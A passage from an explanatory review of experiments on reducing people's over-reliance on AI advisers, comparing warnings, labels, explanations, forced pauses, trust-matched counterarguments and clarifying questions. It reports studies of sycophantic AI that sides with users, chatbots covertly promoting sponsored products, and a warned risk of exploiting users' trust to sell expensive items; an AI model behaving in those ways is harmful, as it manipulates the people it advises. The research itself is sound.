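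These results do not show that the tool improved calibration. Every reply was false, so a tool that made people doubt everything would have looked just as successful as one that helped them tell true claims from false ones. The study mainly measured how credible people found the information, which is closer to trust than to reliance. People who chose to check may already have been more doubtful, which would exaggerate the tool's apparent effect. Each person had only one exchange with the assistant, so a conversational manner had no time to create closeness.

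The benefit of links to sources depends even more on the user's effort. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which sources helped people reject a language model's wrong answers but made them less willing to ask follow-up questions. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, web searches did not predict higher accuracy, but consulting another AI did. However, participants chose whether to consult one, so the more careful ones may have done so more often.

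A second adviser is most useful when it makes different mistakes. Suppose two AIs each answer 100 two-option questions and get 80 right, with independent errors. They will disagree on about 32 questions, including 16 of the 20 that the first AI got wrong. A user who investigated only the disagreements could catch 80% of the first AI's errors by checking about a third of its answers. If the second AI repeated 15 of the first one's 20 errors, the user could catch only five this way. Two chatbots trained on similar text, or told only the user's side of a quarrel, could easily share that many mistakes.

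### Training people in advance

If the effects of training lasted, it would take less time per answer than a checking step. But Buçinca and colleagues note that in medicine, steps taken at the moment of diagnosis have improved accuracy more than teaching doctors about common errors of judgement. A doctor may understand a bias and still not think of it when examining a patient.

Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried a more active form of training in *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*. Inoculation prepares people for misleading arguments by letting them practise against weaker versions, in this case with a chatbot called Forty. In a comparison with 65 people, talking to Forty increased their resistance to health misinformation more than reading or writing about it, according to the University of Oulu's *Research: AI chatbot shows promise in combating health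 misinformation*. The study concerned misinformation in general, so it is not known whether the training would help people reject a chatbot's wrong advice without also making them reject its correct advice.

Help from an AI does not necessarily teach people to manage without it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news items were real or fake. Discussing the items with an AI improved their accuracy by an average of 21%, but by the fourth week, their accuracy on new items without help had fallen by 15.3%. Boredom could explain some of the fall, but a month of good explanations did not give people a lasting ability to spot false news, which they would need if their usual adviser made a mistake.

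### Track records and explanations

People respond to feedback about accuracy, so seeing how often an adviser has been right can correct an impression based on its manner. But a single overall score does not help them decide which answers to accept. Suppose a user is right 75% of the time on both travel and tax questions, while an AI is right 90% of the time on travel and 60% on tax. If the two kinds of question are equally common, the AI's overall score is also 75%, which gives the user no reason to prefer the AI's answers to their own. With a separate score for each topic, the user could follow the AI on travel, ignore it on tax and be right 82.5% of the time.

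Companies could calculate such scores for questions with known answers, but not for advice about whether to leave a partner. Even on factual questions, a score from a standard test might not apply to an AI that adapts its answers to each user's opinions.

Explanations, unlike scores, should in principle expose the faults in a particular answer, but people often treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. In the used-car experiment, a fuller account of the AI's reasoning raised acceptance of correct and wrong advice by similar amounts. *AI Watchdog* reports that across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. An explanation that points to a sentence in a contract may meet this condition, because the user can read the sentence, but one about why a friend has become distant probably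 doesn't, because the user has nothing to compare it with.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* also tested highlighting the words that GPT-4o was least certain of. On the law school questions, this lowered acceptance of wrong advice from 56% to 38% and acceptance of correct advice from 66% to 52%, although the drop for correct advice could be due to chance. People who saw the highlighting rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful. Hedged wording has a similar purpose, and both methods depend on the AI being less certain where it is wrong.

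### Warnings and reminders that the adviser is a machine

The simplest intervention, a standard note after every answer, worked best on the law school questions. It reminded people to verify the information because the AI might not know their full context. Acceptance of wrong advice fell from 56% to 44%, while acceptance of correct advice rose slightly, from 66% to 71%. The improvement in the ratio of the two rates was statistically significant (p = .04), but this was one of many comparisons, and the note had no clear effect on the ratio in the bean task. The note took little extra time to read, but people rated the advice as less helpful when it was included.

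Reminders that the adviser is an AI have done less. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Their support rose by 12.6 points out of 100 when the chatbot had no label and by 13.1 points when a label identified it as an AI. The results ruled out a label effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. The label also made no meaningful difference to how warm or manipulative the chatbot seemed, even though 97.8% of those who saw the label remembered it.

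*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found a similar result for written policy messages, which were about equally persuasive whether they were labeled as written by an expert AI, labeled as written by a human policy expert, or not labeled. These results are unsurprising if people already know they are talking to an AI, or care more about the arguments than about who makes them.

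Telling people what an AI is trying to do may work better than telling them what it is. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that disclosing a chatbot's intention to persuade reduced its influence on people's support for policies. Because there is no correct level of support for a policy, the result does not show whether people became better at separating good arguments from bad ones.

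A warning about a chatbot's motives can also fail. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose a book with a chatbot's help. One group learned beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label beside them. The warning and label apparently didn't make the persuasion obvious. When the researchers later explained the whole experiment, about 5% of this group gave up the promoted book they had chosen, almost exactly the same drop as in groups that had received no warning. Most people kept their book, though some may simply have wanted to read it.

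*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) is more relevant to close relationships with an AI, because the advice was about people's personal lives and the AI sided with the user. A label saying only that the adviser was an AI changed neither people's opinion of it nor its influence. Labels that described sycophancy and its effects changed people's opinion of the AI but did not reliably reduce its influence on them.

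The researchers suggest that a warning affects how people evaluate an AI when they stop to think about it, while sycophancy may work by making them feel understood and cared for. They also suggest that a detailed warning could make people wrongly believe they understand the system, a belief that earlier research has linked to greater reliance.

Telling people that advice is personalised has a similar problem. Rahman and colleagues' participants noticed that the AI was using facts about their lives and said it had influenced them, but they still moved towards its ranking. A notice saying that the AI had used their profile would have told them little they didn't already know. A more useful disclosure might show how the advice changes without the profile. If an AI recommends leaving a job only when it knows the user dislikes the manager, the user could then decide whether that fact deserves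 so much weight.

### When disclosure increases compliance

Disclosing an adviser's conflict of interest can make people follow advice that they trust less. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain report six experiments on advisers with such a conflict, for example a professional who earns more if the client accepts a recommendation. Disclosure could increase the pressure people felt to follow the advice, because they now knew what the adviser stood to gain and felt obliged to help. The pressure was weaker when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict.

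*Insinuation Anxiety* (2018), by the same researchers, reports another source of pressure, found in three experiments with medical scenarios and a field experiment with real money. After a disclosure, people worried that rejecting the advice would seem to accuse the adviser of bias. A patient who has just heard that her surgeon earns more from operations may find it harder to decline one politely.

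People may also take a disclosure as a sign of expertise. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that a blogger's disclosure could make readers trust the blogger's expertise more and find the post more persuasive. The effect was weaker when readers thought carefully about the disclosure. The researchers argue that readers otherwise use it as a shortcut for judging expertise.

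It is unclear how much of this applies to AI. Most users probably feel no duty to help a chatbot's maker earn money. Someone who regards the chatbot as a friend might feel some of the same pressure, particularly if the chatbot itself says it would benefit from the user's choice. A notice from the app store or a regulator would avoid that problem. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) argues for policies that resolve conflicts of interest instead of just revealing them. For a chatbot that recommends products, that could mean preventing the maker from earning commission on its advice.

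### Advisers that respond to trust

With a fixed warning, people who trust an AI too much see the same message as people who trust it too little. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, instead varied what the AI showed according to the user's current trust. Doctors answered 30 questions each on medical diagnoses, and other participants answered 30 each on school science. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's advice, made a final decision, learned the correct answer and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

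Doctors accepted more of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust in it was high (26%, compared with 8% when it was lower) and rejected more of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low (68%, compared with 40% otherwise). The researchers therefore had the AI explain why its answer might be wrong when trust was above 8, and why it might be right when trust was below 5.

When users' trust was high, showing them arguments against the AI's answer reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23%. The combined rate of accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice fell by 19% to 36%, so users were not simply rejecting everything. Showing the arguments every time was less effective, perhaps because users stopped reading them closely. On science questions with an overconfident AI, users with high trust even did worse when the arguments were always shown than when they saw none.

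A forced ten-second pause after the advice also reduced over-reliance when trust was high, so part of the benefit may come from slowing people down. A message claiming the AI was thinking harder did not lead people with low trust to accept more of its correct advice.

The method also worked with a real language model, a small version of Llama 3.1. At moments of high trust, acceptance of wrong advice fell from 56% to 42%. At moments of low trust, acceptance of correct advice rose from 35% to 56%. However, each group had only 30 people, and the intervention could have changed who reached high or low trust, so these comparisons may be between different kinds of people.

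The method would be difficult to use outside a laboratory. People had to rate their trust after every question, and none of five ways of estimating it from their earlier exchanges with the AI could reliably identify moments of high or low trust. People also formed these ratings while learning the correct answers, which chatbot users often never find out. Srinivasan and Thomason warn that developers could use such estimates to manipulate people. For example, a company could recommend an expensive product when a customer's trust was highest.

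### Questions that challenge users and questions that reassure them

An adviser can also encourage deliberation by asking questions. Zheng and colleagues cite research in which questions about a language model's claims helped people recognise which claims were flawed. But in their own experiment, they found that questions about the user's preferences can have the opposite effect.

In one experiment, 180 people received everyday tasks such as planning a trip or buying a smart lock, each with three firm requirements. An AI assistant either answered immediately or first asked two questions about what the person wanted. Every participant received one answer that met all the requirements and two answers that each failed one requirement. For example, an answer might recommend a lock that the person could install themselves, as they wished, but that would take two weeks to arrive when the task required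 installation within a week.

People who had answered the questions accepted 76% of the correct answers unchanged, compared with 61% among people who had not. They also accepted 52% of the faulty answers, compared with 39%. The increases were nearly equal, so the questions made people more willing to accept answers but no better at choosing which ones to accept. The questions also cut the average time spent reading an answer from 81 seconds to 55.

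Participants felt that the assistant understood them better and were more satisfied with it, but their general trust in it did not change. They accepted errors more often in parts of the answer that the questions had covered (60%) than in other parts (43%). When the assistant was right about their preferences, people apparently took it to be right about the rest of that decision too.

The experiment is some of the clearest evidence that feeling understood can make people check less, although the feeling came from two clarifying questions and not from a long relationship. The researchers had fixed the number of errors in advance, so the questions could not make the answers more accurate. In ordinary use, clarifying questions might prevent enough mistakes to make up for the reduced checking. An assistant could also reduce the risk by asking for preferences first and then listing the firm requirements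 so the user can check the answer against them.

### A less friendly manner

Making an AI less warm would probably not improve calibration. The evidence that warmth increases reliance is mixed, and in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, warmth raised acceptance of correct and wrong advice by almost the same amount, so removing it would probably lower both. Liao and Sundar found that a less conversational assistant was less believable when it was wrong, but they did not test whether it was also less believable when it was right.

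The case for reducing warmth is stronger where warmth makes the advice itself worse, as it did in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments with models trained to be warm. Users would then receive fewer wrong answers, even if they accepted those answers just as readily. Better filters on an AI's memory could help in the same way. However, people feel less understood when an AI's manner is colder, as they did in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues. That could matter to someone who would otherwise tell nobody about a symptom or a debt.

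### How the interventions compare

The table includes experiments that measured how people responded to wrong advice. Most tested advisers that people had never used before. The figures from *To Rely or Not to Rely?* are for the law school questions, and those from Srinivasan and Thomason are for the test with a real language model.

| Intervention | Study | Sample | Acceptance of wrong advice | Acceptance of correct advice | Familiar or warm adviser? |
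|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering first, waiting or requesting advice | Buçinca and colleagues | 199 | 64% to 48% | Accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67% (estimated) | Neither |
| Questions about the AI's plan | Ghosh and colleagues | 214 | No clear change | No clear change | Neither |
| AI withholds its answer | *To Rely or Not to Rely?* | 400 in all groups | 56% to 37% | 66% to 58%, possibly by chance | Neither |
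| Uncertain words highlighted | *To Rely or Not to Rely?* | 400 in all groups | 56% to 38% | 66% to 52%, possibly by chance | Neither |
| Reminder to verify | *To Rely or Not to Rely?* | 400 in all groups | 56% to 44% | 66% to 71%, possibly by chance | Neither |
| Verification button | Liao and Sundar | 477 | Lower among those who clicked | Not tested | Conversational for some, not familiar |
| Explanations matched to trust | Srinivasan and Thomason | 60 | 56% to 42% when trust was high | 35% to 56% when trust was low | Up to 30 questions of experience, not warm |
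| Questions about preferences | Zheng and colleagues | 180 | 39% to 52% | 61% to 76% | Seemed to understand the user, not familiar |

Explanations matched to users' trust had the best combined result, although several other interventions reduced acceptance of wrong advice by more. The matched explanations also made people accept much more correct advice when trust was low. The experiment that tested them was small and relied on constant feedback and trust ratings. The reminder to verify is much easier to use, but its benefit appeared in only one of two tasks.

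### Why the gains might fade with habit

None of these experiments tested an intervention on people who had used an adviser for months or felt emotionally close to it. *AI Watchdog* reports that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had yet tested forced deliberation as a defence against manipulation in longer AI conversations. The closest evidence is Srinivasan and Thomason's 30-question experiment, which gave people some experience of the adviser but no relationship with it.

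A reminder that works on the first day may go unread by the hundredth. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* compares this to alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that are usually unfounded. This could happen faster with a more accurate AI. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a user who checks every answer will find no errors in 19 out of 20, and may reasonably conclude that checking wastes time.

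People also tend to avoid mental effort. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes an analysis of more than 100 studies that found this across a wide range of tasks and people. A user who must answer first can type anything to get past the question, and one who must wait can look at another screen. Users have less reason to learn such tricks in a 15-minute experiment.

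A ten-second pause after every reply could also take up about two hours a week for someone who used a chatbot as much as Bowen Wan reportedly did. A developer could limit the pauses to medical or financial advice, but would then need a reliable way to recognise such advice in a friendly conversation.

Matching explanations to trust may not work for someone who is fond of a chatbot, because they may trust it highly all the time. They would then see counterarguments to its advice with every answer, whether or not the counterarguments were needed, and this constant version worked less well in the experiments. They might even take these as a sign of the chatbot's honesty and trust it more.

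Users can also switch to an adviser that doesn't slow them down. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, participants gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. A company that introduced such designs would risk losing customers, and those most attached to easy, reassuring advice might leave first.
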